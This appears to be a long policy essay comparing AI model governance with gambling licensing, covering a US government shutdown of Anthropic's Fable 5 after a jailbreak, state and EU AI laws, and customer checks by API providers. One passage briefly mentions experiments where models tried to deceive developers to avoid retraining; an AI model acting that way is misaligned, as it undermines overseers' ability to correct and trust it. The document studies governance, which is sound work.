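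The condition also changes as testing raises or lowers q. An order that was reasonable on a Friday night may be unreasonable ten days later, so the case for acting quickly supports a short-lived order. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) proposes requiring a written finding of broad, ongoing harm before any such order. Congress would get the finding within 48 hours, and the order would expire after 30 days unless the government produced new evidence.

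The government could have published its reasons without much risk once Anthropic's new classifier was ready. There is a limited case for secrecy, because publishing a working jailbreak would help attackers and "is informed" letters are private by design. But Anthropic itself described the Fable 5 jailbreak in general terms once the classifier was ready, and the Gambling Commission described the seven-day gap in Petfre's monitoring after Petfre had dealt with it.

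Critics came from across the political spectrum. The libertarian Cato Institute complained that the rule was not public, nobody could have planned for it, the legal authority was doubtful and the government did not treat similar companies alike. Rozenshtein, a law professor who thinks the legal theory is at least plausible, called the result a "standardless" letter based on contested facts. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee that questioned Kessler, objected to making major policy through private letters to individual companies. More than 100 cybersecurity specialists signed an open letter against the order. *On Fable and Export Controls* (2026), by AI Village, which helped to draft the open letter, accepts that governments may regulate AI companies but calls for a transparent process.

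Some critics also suspected that a grudge against Anthropic was behind the order. The Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" in March, after a dispute over how the military could use its models, and the two were still in court. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export order. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called it "simply cartoonish" and could not tell whether it was "lawfare against Anthropic" or extreme caution about national security. According to CFR's *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, some people instead traced the ban to Anthropic's decision to share a powerful version of the model with a South Korean telecoms company without White House permission.

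Outsiders cannot tell which of these explanations is right, because Lutnick's letter gave no reasons. A bookmaker that suspects unfair treatment can at least compare its case with the Gambling Commission's statements about its competitors. In June, Anthropic had no other case to compare with its own, though GPT-5.6 soon provided one.

### A licence in all but name

OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, had planned to release GPT-5.6 openly on 26 June. At the government's request, it began with a preview for a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, quotes OpenAI's announcement and Axios's report of 8 July that the administration had given "the green light" for a broad launch. The White House denied having approved or disapproved the release, according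 to Axios's *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026). thezvi's *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said the company did not want such limited releases to become the long-term arrangement.

Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, took the GPT-5.6 request as a sign that the policy was not aimed at Anthropic alone. The comparison only partly defends the government against a charge of favouritism, because OpenAI got a request before its launch, while Anthropic got a binding order three days after launching.

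OpenAI's compliance is also the best evidence that the order gave the government leverage over other companies. The Fable episode raised every developer's estimate of r, the earlier inequality's term for the chance of losing permission to sell. In July, Kessler openly told the committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". OpenAI might have agreed to a limited preview anyway, since it works with the government in other ways, but it would have been hard to refuse a request from an official who had just shut off a competitor's product.

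The government can do some of what a licensing authority does: stop a model, attach terms to its return and influence when a new one launches. But there is no application, suitability check or published standard, and no statute gives any agency the job. Ball had already called the White House's earlier intervention over Mythos an "informal, highly improvised licensing regime". Transformer said the June order created "the worst version" of a licensing system because it was arbitrary and came after the launch, although its writer thinks some government oversight of dangerous models is probably necessary. Anthropic agrees about the oversight. Bills in Congress would create a legal power to restrict models.

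Sacks had defended the order against Anthropic. But within weeks, after the GPT-5.6 request, he warned that restricting access to the best American models would undercut Trump's strategy for winning the AI race, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

#### The unpublished framework

The White House said on 3 August that the voluntary framework was complete, but refused to say what it contained or who had seen it (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). It planned to show the text only to participating companies. By mid-October it had still not published the framework, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed basic unknowns, including which models the framework covers and whether companies can still share models with foreign governments.

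Three people familiar with the policy told POLITICO that it would exempt open-weight models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). The burden would then fall only on companies that can withdraw their models.

A secret standard makes it harder for developers to design or test a model to fall just below the threshold. The Atlantic Council proposes keeping technical details classified where necessary but publishing the criteria, the notice period and the route of appeal, none of which would help anyone cheat. Secrecy also favours companies that have already read the rules. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the White House largely left open-source developers out of its preview and that a coalition of groups from left and right wants the text released. Officials had also told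 CAISI to stop publishing its model reviews while agencies put the June order into effect, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

In late September six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with the White House. It calls for independent audits and strong internal controls. Duball describes the approach as self-regulation in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The written commitment is voluntary, and AI companies also face a possible shutdown that no published rule describes.

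### What switching off a hosted model takes

Licence revocation is technically easy to apply to hosted models. Within hours, Anthropic withdrew a product that it said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Access to Fable 5 also stopped on the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which are identifiable companies too. The shutdown did not require a manager to take over contracts with thousands of staff, as Finkelstein feared would happen at Crown's casino.

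The threat was also easier to carry out than one against an established casino. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, so few businesses could have rebuilt their software around it, and Anthropic's other models were still running. Crown's Sydney casino was similarly vulnerable because it had not yet opened. It would be much harder to withdraw a model that hospitals and banks had used for a year, or all of one provider's models at once. Even with this order, Rozenshtein thought the government wanted a quick settlement because a long ban could shake confidence in the American AI industry.

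The order failed in its targeting. Commerce wanted to keep the models from foreign nationals, but Anthropic could comply that evening only by cutting off access for everyone. CFR adds that foreign nationals helped build and maintain the models, so a strict ban could have shut out some of the engineers needed to fix the jailbreak.

Transformer suspects that officials knew all this and used a rule about foreigners to get a ban on everyone. That may be right, but better information about customers made a limited reopening possible two weeks later. Commerce could restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 organisations because it had their names and had judged the "diversion risks", the danger that access would end up with the wrong people (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026)). It could not do the same for Fable 5, whose users were anonymous members of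 the public.

Better identity checks by providers would narrow the gap, though a name and a payment card do not establish citizenship. To enforce a ban by nationality, providers would need a passport or similar proof from every user, including Americans. Suspending only new accounts, or only customers without a verified business, would be much easier and might catch more of the people a government worries about.

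### The customers who lost access

Nobody has published an estimate of what the shutdown cost. Ordinary users lost a model they had only just received, but they could fall back on an older one. Some of the organisations that used Mythos 5 to find flaws in their own systems had less to fall back on, because that ability was their reason for having it. Katie Moussouris, who runs the cybersecurity firm Luta Security, said that the kind of information the jailbreak produced was far more valuable to defenders than to attackers. If she is right, the order hurt the defenders it was meant to protect more than it hurt attackers.

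Foreign customers waited longest and had the least say. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation, and that the EU lost it days later. All the organisations that Lutnick approved on 26 June were American. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* quotes Bruno Retailleau, a former French interior minister, who wrote that a country that depends on others for its technology can be "unplugged overnight". A foreign government has no vote in Washington and no contract with the Commerce Department, so its main protection is a second supplier.

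The Gambling Commission told BresBet how to treat its customers during the suspension. No one has reported Commerce giving a similar instruction to Anthropic, whose customers learned of the order from the company. A law that grants the power to suspend a model could easily address this by requiring every provider to keep an older model ready to take over and to tell business customers in advance which one it would be. Where the danger is limited to a few uses, the law could also let verified customers finish work in progress before the model is shut off.

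## AI laws in the US states and the EU: duties without a licence

The Commerce Department shut off Fable 5 without having published a standard for models to meet. California, New York and Illinois have laws that set duties for AI developers but give nobody the power to withdraw a model. The European Union's AI Act includes duties and a withdrawal power, but companies don't need permission to launch a model.

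### What the three states require

The state laws apply to frontier developers, companies that have trained or started to train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Most duties and all fines fall on large developers, whose revenue (including affiliates) passed $500 million in the previous year.

California's law, SB 53, came first, and the other two follow its structure. AGORA's online collection of AI laws includes the law's text as *California SB 53* (2025). Large developers must publish a safety framework explaining how they decide whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe and what they do about the risk. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The incident counts only if the model gave expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack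 or serious crime without human supervision, or escaped control.

With each new model, the developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It can also be fined for breaking its own framework.

New York's version is the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The Illinois law is SB 315, which lawyers at the firm Skadden summarise in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

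| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the full duties | Frontier developers with over $500m in annual revenue | Same | Same |
| What they publish | Safety framework, and a report with each new model | Same | Same, plus a redacted audit report |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if lives are in immediate danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
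| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum fine | $1m per violation | $1m for the first violation, $3m for each later one | $1m for the first violation, $3m for each later one |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with the framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |

The California and New York laws define "critical safety incident" narrowly. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. A model that deceives its developer counts only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The Amazon researchers who found the Fable 5 jailbreak hurt nobody, so Anthropic would probably not have had to report it under either law.

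The laws also leave out some companies that a gambling regulator would cover. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), New York's law does not cover companies that only host other developers' models or build products on them. In Britain, a company that hosts somebody else's casino game would need its own licence.

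### Registration in New York and audits in Illinois

New York's law comes closest to a licence. Under the amended text from the New York State Legislature, from 1 January 2027 a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. It must also pay a share of the oversight office's costs. A privately held company must name everyone who owns 5% or more of it, much as an applicant for a British gambling licence must name everyone who holds 3% or more.

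The British regulator then decides whether those people are fit to run a gambling business, whereas New York's office only collects the names. It has no legal power to reject a statement because a developer is unsafe, or to cancel one later. A developer that fails to file can be fined $1,000 a day. Illinois requires a similar filing, renewed every year.

Registration still helps identify the operator, which is the first thing licensing needs. The office will know whom to contact and will publish a list of the developers that have filed. The office is still small. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported its first full-time hire in September. The attorney general, who has to sue to collect the main fines, announced a separate AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI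 Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). She also has an older, general power to ask a court to stop a business that repeatedly breaks the law. She might try to use it against an AI developer, but a judge would have to agree.

Illinois relies more on outside checks. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it complies with the law and whether its internal controls work. The developer must send the auditor's report to the state and publish a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving it.

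The developer chooses and pays the auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. A developer could also pass by following a weak framework. A bad report does not affect the developer's right to operate, because it does not need a licence. In Britain, by contrast, the Gambling Commission made an audit a condition of Evolution's licence, so failing to carry it out would have put the licence at risk.

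### What a $1 million fine amounts to

Consider a developer with annual revenue of $500 million, roughly the smallest company that has the full duties. The maximum fine for a first violation of the RAISE Act is

$1 million / $500 million = 0.2% of annual revenue.

The company takes in that much in about 17.5 hours. The comparison with Britain assumes a breach that lasts a year and treats all of the company's revenue as if it were gross gambling yield:

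| Penalty | Amount | Share of annual revenue |
|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act, first violation | Up to $1m | 0.2% |
| RAISE Act, each later violation | Up to $3m | 0.6% |
| British level 1 (least serious) | Under $5m | Under 1% |
| British level 3 | $15m to just under $25m | 3% to just under 5% |
| British level 5 (most serious) | $50m to $75m | 10% to 15% |

New York's highest penalty for a first violation, $1 million, falls in the band that the Gambling Commission uses for the least serious breaches. The penalty is a smaller share of revenue for larger companies. For a developer with $20 billion in revenue, it is 0.005%.

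The comparison makes British penalties look larger than they are, because the Commission counts only the revenue earned under the licence in question, and the British bands are starting points that a settlement can reduce. New York's cap also applies to each violation, so ten violations could cost the smaller company up to $28 million, or 5.6% of its revenue.

The state laws create no licence that a company could lose, so in the earlier inequality r(V − V0) is zero and only the expected fine remains. Suppose that finishing a safety test would delay a launch and cost the company one day's sales, about $1.4 million. A $1 million fine, even if it were certain, would not make it worth waiting. Other pressures, such as lawsuits, might. The RAISE Act leaves companies' other legal duties in place, and a developer that broke its own published framework would give useful evidence to anyone suing it.

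### The EU's power to withdraw a model

The AI Act covers companies that put general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are based, as Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) explain in *Regulating AI Agents*. Companies don't apply for permission. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. The company must then notify the European Commission within two weeks, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents without undue delay.

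The Act gives the European Commission several ways to respond:

1. It can demand documents and information from the company.
2. It can evaluate the model itself, or appoint experts to do so.
3. Under Article 93, it can ask the company to comply with its duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
4. If the company refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

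Before step 3, the Commission can open a "structured dialogue" with the company and make binding any promises the company offers. This is fairly close to the enforcement pyramid, because the regulator can try several milder responses before asking for a withdrawal. The company can challenge a fine in the EU's courts.

The duties on general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission's enforcement powers only started on 2 August 2026. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The EU postponed its separate rules for high-risk AI systems, some to December 2027 and others to August 2028, but did not postpone those for general-purpose models. In early December 2026 the withdrawal power was four months old, and it was not yet clear how readily the Commission would use it.

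Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that the EU is well prepared. National authorities and the Commission's AI Office share enforcement, which could slow a response to autonomous AI systems, and governments struggle to hire enough technical experts. The detailed guidance for general-purpose models is a voluntary code of practice, and Gardhouse and colleagues worry that industry's role in setting standards could weaken the rules.

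| Feature | British gambling licence | US state laws | EU AI Act, general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission before trading | Yes | No, but New York and Illinois require registration | No |
| Check that owners and managers are suitable | Yes | No | No |
| Who sets the detailed rules | The regulator | Mostly the company, in its own framework | The Act, with a voluntary code |
| Largest fine | Usually 15% of yield during the breach, before adjustments | $1m, or $3m for a repeat in New York and Illinois | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m |
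| Power to stop the service | Suspension or revocation | None | Restriction, withdrawal or recall |

### Proposals for an AI licence

The idea of licensing AI predates all of the state laws. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed to a US Senate committee an agency that would license AI projects above a certain level of capability and could revoke those licences. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a framework for such an agency.

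Under their plan, an independent body would have licensed companies that built advanced general-purpose models or AI for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. To keep a licence, a company would have needed to manage its risks, test models before release and report incidents. The body could have audited applicants, and its staff would have faced strict conflict-of-interest rules. Congress did not enact the plan.

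Academics were making similar proposals. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung and colleagues (2023) called for safety standards, registration and reporting, and a way to enforce the standards, possibly through a licence to release a frontier model or even to train one. New York's law now requires registration and much of the reporting, but it lets developers largely decide what the standards contain.

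Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that the law should regulate companies instead of individual models. Their best evidence against a threshold based on training compute is OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024 that beat many larger models at mathematics and programming but almost certainly fell below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in a Californian bill of that year. They suggest covering any company that spends more than a set amount on AI research. They don't endorse a licence, but their design would suit one, because a gambling operating licence also belongs to the company, which does not need a new one for each game.

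The most recent proposals focus on emergencies. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let the executive branch restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure, court review and a possible override by Congress. It describes two 2026 bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to address some of these issues.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter AI bill in 2024 but revived parts of it in a September 2026 order (Kuang, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, 2026). The order asks experts to consider a shutoff requirement and independent audits, but does not impose either yet (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*, 2026). In November his office announced next steps towards mandatory safety standards (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework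 is getting even stronger*, 2026). New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, is also considering a kill switch, which would let the company or the government turn off a model in an emergency (Edwards, *Governor Hochul Now Thinks NY May Need a 'Kill Switch' for AI*, 2026).

A kill switch would be useful, but it is only the tip of the enforcement pyramid and would need milder sanctions beneath it.

### Are there standards to put in the conditions?

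Ball and Ramakrishnan think it is too early to write rules about dangerous properties of models because those properties are "murky and contested". In some experiments, for example, models have tried to deceive their developers to avoid being retrained, but researchers disagree about whether models would do this outside the laboratory. Even the amount of calculation used in training is hard to measure. A regulator would have to decide whether to count failed runs, or the calculations used to produce artificial training data, and companies could arrange their training to stay just under the threshold.

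Gambling regulators have managed without a settled definition of harm. Britain's provision 3.4.3 lists signs of harm to watch for and leaves most of the thresholds to the company. The Gambling Commission tightened its rules over several years. The American safety frameworks work in much the same way, since the law lists the topics and the developer fills in the content.

Many gambling companies in Britain set their thresholds too high, which also shows the weakness of this method. AI developers have the same incentive to set lax thresholds, and none of the three state laws clearly allows a regulator to reject one for that reason. New York's office can write rules to implement the Act and add reporting requirements, but these powers may not let it reject a threshold.

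If I were designing such a licence, I would start with conditions that an inspector can check without deciding what makes a model dangerous. A developer could have to keep records of its safety tests and respond to a reported jailbreak within a fixed number of days. Regulators could add technical limits later, perhaps with help from New York's new research centre, which will study whether AI systems are safe and whether people can manipulate them (CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* (2026)).

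### Would a licence protect the big companies?

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it keeps out competitors. He noted that the board regulating American airlines had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. Economists use the term regulatory capture for cases where a regulator serves the industry it oversees instead of the public.

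David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, has accused Anthropic of running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?* in the newsletter Out of Control. Anthropic did support SB 53, while several technology trade groups opposed it or wanted changes, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. But SB 53 does little to hinder start-ups, because companies with revenue under $500 million are exempt from most of its duties and all of its fines. A licence that every developer needed would be a more serious barrier.

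Experience with gambling suggests that the number of licences matters a lot. Britain does not cap its online operating licences, but Victoria has only one casino licence, held by Crown. Having a single licence kept out competitors and made the state reluctant to punish Crown. An AI regulator should therefore license every company that meets the conditions and keep fees low for small ones. Costs can exclude people even without a cap, as they did with the makers of gambling chips.

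#### Evidence of capture

The best evidence on the AI side concerns how companies influenced the laws before any regulator existed, and it mostly shows them weakening the rules:

- California cut SB 53's maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, as an analysis for the California Legislature records. An earlier draft would also have required independent audits from 2030, according to the California Assembly, but the final law has none. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening of the bill to industry lobbying.
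- New York cut its maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Edwards reports that the original law also banned companies from releasing unsafe models, and that the amended one does not. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, says the changes followed pressure from the technology industry.

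For the developer with $500 million in revenue, New York's original fines would have been 2% and 6% of revenue, or levels 2 and 4 on the British scale. The amendment moved both into the lowest band. These examples show successful lobbying but not necessarily capture, since legislators may also have been persuaded that the original bills were badly designed.

The gambling evidence is mixed too. Curaçao's old system, in which private companies sold sub-licences, had a clear structural conflict of interest. Queensland's repeated postponement of Star's suspension is more ambiguous, because the state may have been protecting jobs. The British Gambling Commission let companies delay part of the customer interaction rules, but it later went ahead with financial risk assessments despite strong industry opposition, which is hard to explain if the industry controls the Commission.

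Ayres and Braithwaite, who devised the enforcement pyramid, propose giving public interest groups access to the regulator's information, a seat in negotiations and the right to sue. The state AI laws offer little of this. Incident reports are largely confidential, and private citizens cannot sue under the New York law. They cannot sue under the Illinois law either, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Publishing Illinois's audit reports should help outsiders notice if the regulator is ignoring a problem, unless companies redact the important parts.

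### Political abuse

A government that can shut off a model can also punish a company it dislikes. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration giving the Republican National Committee early access to a powerful model before an election while denying it to the Democrats. A president could also delay one company's model and approve one from a competitor his family had invested in. The government could also require a model to express certain political views as a condition of release.

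These cases are hypothetical, but the general worry is reasonable. Gambling licensing gives regulators a lot of discretion, because judging "integrity" is partly subjective. Nevada's courts defer to the regulator on suitability. That deference made sense when the state was trying to keep out organised crime, but it would be dangerous to give a president the same discretion over companies whose products millions of people use to find information.

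The CFTC's reversal on prediction markets, which benefited Kalshi, shows how quickly politics can change a regulator's position. A later reversal could hurt another company.

The main reply is that the United States already faces the risk of abuse without a licensing law, as the Commerce order showed. A statute could require published grounds and a quick appeal to an independent tribunal, as British gambling law allows. It could also give the power to an agency whose head the president cannot easily dismiss, though the Supreme Court has been narrowing Congress's ability to create such agencies. These safeguards would not make abuse impossible, but they would give the company a better chance of proving it.

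### Slow approval

Before the June order, Kevin Hassett, who directs the White House's National Economic Council, called for an "FDA for AI". The US Food and Drug Administration approves each drug before a company can sell it. Out of Control opposes requiring such approval for AI, but argues that unexplained shutdowns are worse because they will make companies hold back new models.

The harm from routine approval is easy to overstate. If a company releases a model every 90 days and each review takes 30 days, every model arrives 30 days late, but customers still get 90 days with each one. This constant 30-day lag matters most for security fixes and for competition with foreign companies that face no review. In the one recent American example, OpenAI waited 12 days between its limited preview of GPT-5.6 and the reported go-ahead for a broad launch.

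Gambling regulators avoid most of this delay by approving the company once. A British operator can add new games without asking the Commission each time, although an independent laboratory normally has to test them first. An AI licence could work the same way, with outside testing for new models and a full government review only for those that cross a danger threshold. The review would need a deadline, after which the company could launch unless the regulator had objected.

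The American futures rules, which let an exchange certify its own contracts, show the danger of making approval too easy. Kalshi was selling sports contracts across the country before the appeals courts had decided whether state gambling laws applied to them. That may be tolerable for a bet, since a court can order refunds. But if a developer wrongly certified a model that helped people break into hospital systems, a later ruling could not undo the damage. Self-certification would therefore suit minor updates better than a model with substantially stronger hacking abilities.

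## Customer checks by AI API providers

A gambling company must identify its customers and monitor how they play. The state AI laws and the EU's AI Act contain no such rule for companies that sell access to models. The large API providers check some of their customers anyway, most closely those who want help with hacking or biology.

### What providers check now

An ordinary API account needs little more than an email address and a way to pay. Providers cap how many requests each account can send, and the caps usually rise as the customer builds a payment history. The caps mainly ration scarce computing power and limit unpaid bills, but they also restrict how much a new account can do on its first day.

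OpenAI may ask for proof of identity before it opens certain models or features, according to its *API Organization Verification*. It can check a business's name, address and registration number against official records. An individual must show a physical government ID, sometimes with a selfie, and can verify only one account or organisation. Anthropic asks for much the same "for a few use cases", according to its *Identity verification on Claude*. It uses an outside firm, Persona, to collect and store the documents, and can view them on Persona's systems, for example to decide an appeal.

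Allowing each person only one verification makes a ban more effective. Losing an account, like losing a gambling licence, is a penalty only if the customer can't easily replace it. A customer who signed up with an email address can sign up again in minutes with another one, but this is much harder if the provider requires a passport and accepts each person's only once.

#### Vetted access for hacking and biology

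Vetted security teams and life scientists can apply for Mythos, Anthropic's less restricted version of Fable, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, updated in October 2026, describes three tiers for security work, much of which is penetration testing (breaking into a system with the owner's permission to find its weak points).

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
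|---|---|---|---|
| Typical use | Finding and fixing flaws, analysing malicious software | Penetration testing, writing attack tools | Testing power grids, flight systems or bank transfer systems |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None, and the US government takes part in the review |

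Anthropic asks for more evidence when the access it grants is more dangerous. For Defense Access, an organisation must prove its identity, describe its work and confirm some basic security controls. For Red Team Access, it must also confirm that it uses background checks and company-controlled devices. An in-house team must confirm that someone with authority over the target system approves each test in advance.

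At the Blue level of OpenAI's Daybreak programme, the company's standard models refuse less often when verified customers do defensive cybersecurity work. The Red level adds specialised hacking models and requires a separate approval. In deciding, OpenAI considers the applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and whether the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more widely.

The contract terms in OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* closely resemble licence conditions. A customer may use the programme only for approved research, must keep its application up to date, and must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse. OpenAI can suspend access without a refund, "in its sole discretion".

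In effect, the providers license their own customers. They judge suitability, attach conditions and revoke permission. But a British gambling company can appeal to an independent tribunal, while OpenAI's customers can appeal only where the company offers an appeal. OpenAI also does not give details of individual verification decisions. A rejected customer can try a competitor, but this helps less when only two or three companies sell the capability it needs.

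#### Monitoring and bans

Classifiers screen requests to the most capable models as they arrive. Since 9 June 2026 Anthropic has also required prompts and answers for these models to be kept for 30 days, including those of business customers whose data it previously did not keep. The reason, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, is that some misuse becomes visible only across many requests, such as when a customer keeps rewording a refused request. By default no employee can read the stored conversations, but a small group can review those that the automated system flags.

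Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, nearly eight times the 1.45 million it reported for the previous six months. The rise could reflect more customers, more abuse or better detection, and the total does not show which. It also combines API customers with chatbot users, and people planning cyberattacks with people in countries Anthropic does not serve. Companies that copy models through distillation can use thousands of fake accounts, so a few such operations could make up a sizeable part of the total.

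Customers appealed against 398,000 of the bans, and Anthropic reversed 42,000. That is about 11% of appeals but 0.4% of bans. The share of wrongful bans probably lies between those figures, since some wrongly banned customers don't appeal, and those who know they broke the rules have less reason to.

OpenAI and Anthropic also publish accounts of particular cases. By October 2025 OpenAI had reported disrupting more than 40 networks of abusive users since February 2024. The following month Anthropic described a spying campaign that had used Claude against roughly thirty organisations and got into a few of them. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic took about ten days to map the operation and banned accounts as it found them. These reports partly serve the same purpose as the Gambling Commission's public statements, because they warn competitors what to look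 for. However, the companies choose which cases to publish, and outsiders don't know how many they missed.

### Which checks the law requires

Very little of this is compulsory. The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Practice | Legal duty |
|---|---|
| Identifying API customers | No general duty in the US or the EU. American sanctions law bars companies from serving certain people, which is a reason to look |
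| Vetting customers for dangerous abilities | None. The EU's voluntary code gives it as one example of a safeguard |
| Monitoring use and banning accounts | No specific duty, though California can fine a large developer that breaks its own published safety framework |
| Reporting child sexual abuse material | US law requires a report once the provider knows of the material, but no search for it |
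| Publishing moderation figures | The EU's Digital Services Act requires them for some features of Claude's website |

The California rule gives voluntary checks some legal force. A developer whose framework includes monitoring for cyberattacks can't quietly drop that monitoring, but it can write a vaguer framework the next year.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the main schemes that regulate AI by the amount of computation used in training, and finds that none attaches a duty to the use of the finished model. That slightly understates the EU's law, which also requires developers to reduce risks from a model's use but lets them decide whether to do so by checking customers.

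### Proposals for mandatory checks

Banks have had to verify their customers for decades, and Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed the same for companies that rent out the computing power needed to train AI. Their scheme has four parts:

1. The government sets a threshold of total calculations, high enough to leave out ordinary customers, and revises it as training becomes more efficient.
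2. Cloud companies verify customers above the threshold, keep records, and report any that match a high-risk profile.
3. The Commerce Department builds the staff and expertise to run the scheme.
4. The United States persuades other countries to adopt similar rules.

Much of the case for this scheme also applies to API providers. A cloud company can cut off a customer at any time, whereas a government can't recall a chip after export. The company also knows how much each customer uses, because it bills them for that usage.

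Training is a good target for customer checks because so few customers reach the threshold. A leading AI chip of that period could realistically do 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations per second, so reaching 10²⁶ calculations would take one chip about 69 million hours, or 24,000 chips about four months. A cloud company would almost certainly notice a customer using that much computing power. Anyone splitting the work between several clouds would be harder to spot, which is why Egan and Heim want the companies to cooperate. Their proposal doesn't cover the use of finished models.

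In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a similar rule. It would have required American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers, make their foreign resellers do the same, and report foreigners who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The identity checks were based on President Trump's January 2021 order, and the reports on AI training were based on President Biden's 2023 order on AI. Commerce had not finalized the rule when Trump returned to office in January 2025 and revoked Biden's order, which removed the basis for the reporting requirement.

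Even if the rule had been finalised, it would probably have missed most API customers. It covered services on which customers run software of their own choosing, and someone who only sends prompts to a hosted model does not run their own software on the service.

More recent proposals do cover access to models. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes giving people access to the most capable systems only according to their need and responsibility. Hosted services would check identity, keep logs and be able to revoke access, so that each use could be traced to someone accountable. The paper also proposes that nobody build or deploy systems above a further limit. Anthropic and OpenAI already have similar controls for hacking and biology, but this plan would apply them to the whole model, so even a novelist who wanted the best available system would have to show a legitimate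 need.

Ansari surveyed 20 tools that such a rule could use and found that 15, including account identification, rate limits and shut-off switches, already have a commercial basis. They work tolerably well when the provider cooperates and the customer isn't very skilled. Account identification, for example, was adequate against only two of the six kinds of attack where it was relevant. It is also less thorough than the full checks that banks make, because a provider can trace every request to an account without knowing who is behind it.

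### The three duties applied to a provider

Suppose a regulator rewrote the British rule that Petfre broke, with its duties to identify, act and evaluate, for API providers.

To identify misuse, a provider would have to monitor every account from the day it opened. Most of the seven indicators that gambling companies must use have a rough equivalent:

| Gambling indicator | Closest equivalent for an API |
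|---|---|
| Amount spent | Number and size of requests |
| Patterns in spending | Sudden jumps, or use that doesn't fit the customer's business |
| Time spent | Constant automated use from an account registered to one person |
| Behaviour, such as chasing losses | Repeatedly rewording requests that the model refused |
| What the customer tells staff | The purpose given at sign-up, compared with actual use |
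| Use of tools such as deposit limits | Little equivalent, since few customers ask an API to restrain them |
| Signs in the account | Failed payments, or payment details shared by many accounts |

The provider would set its own thresholds for most of these, as gambling companies do.

A provider would need a scale of responses. It could refuse a request, pass it to a less capable model, ask for identification, cut the account's limit, suspend the account or close it. Anthropic already does several of these things, including passing some security questions from Fable to one of its Opus models. If the signs of misuse were already strong, a provider would have to skip the milder steps.

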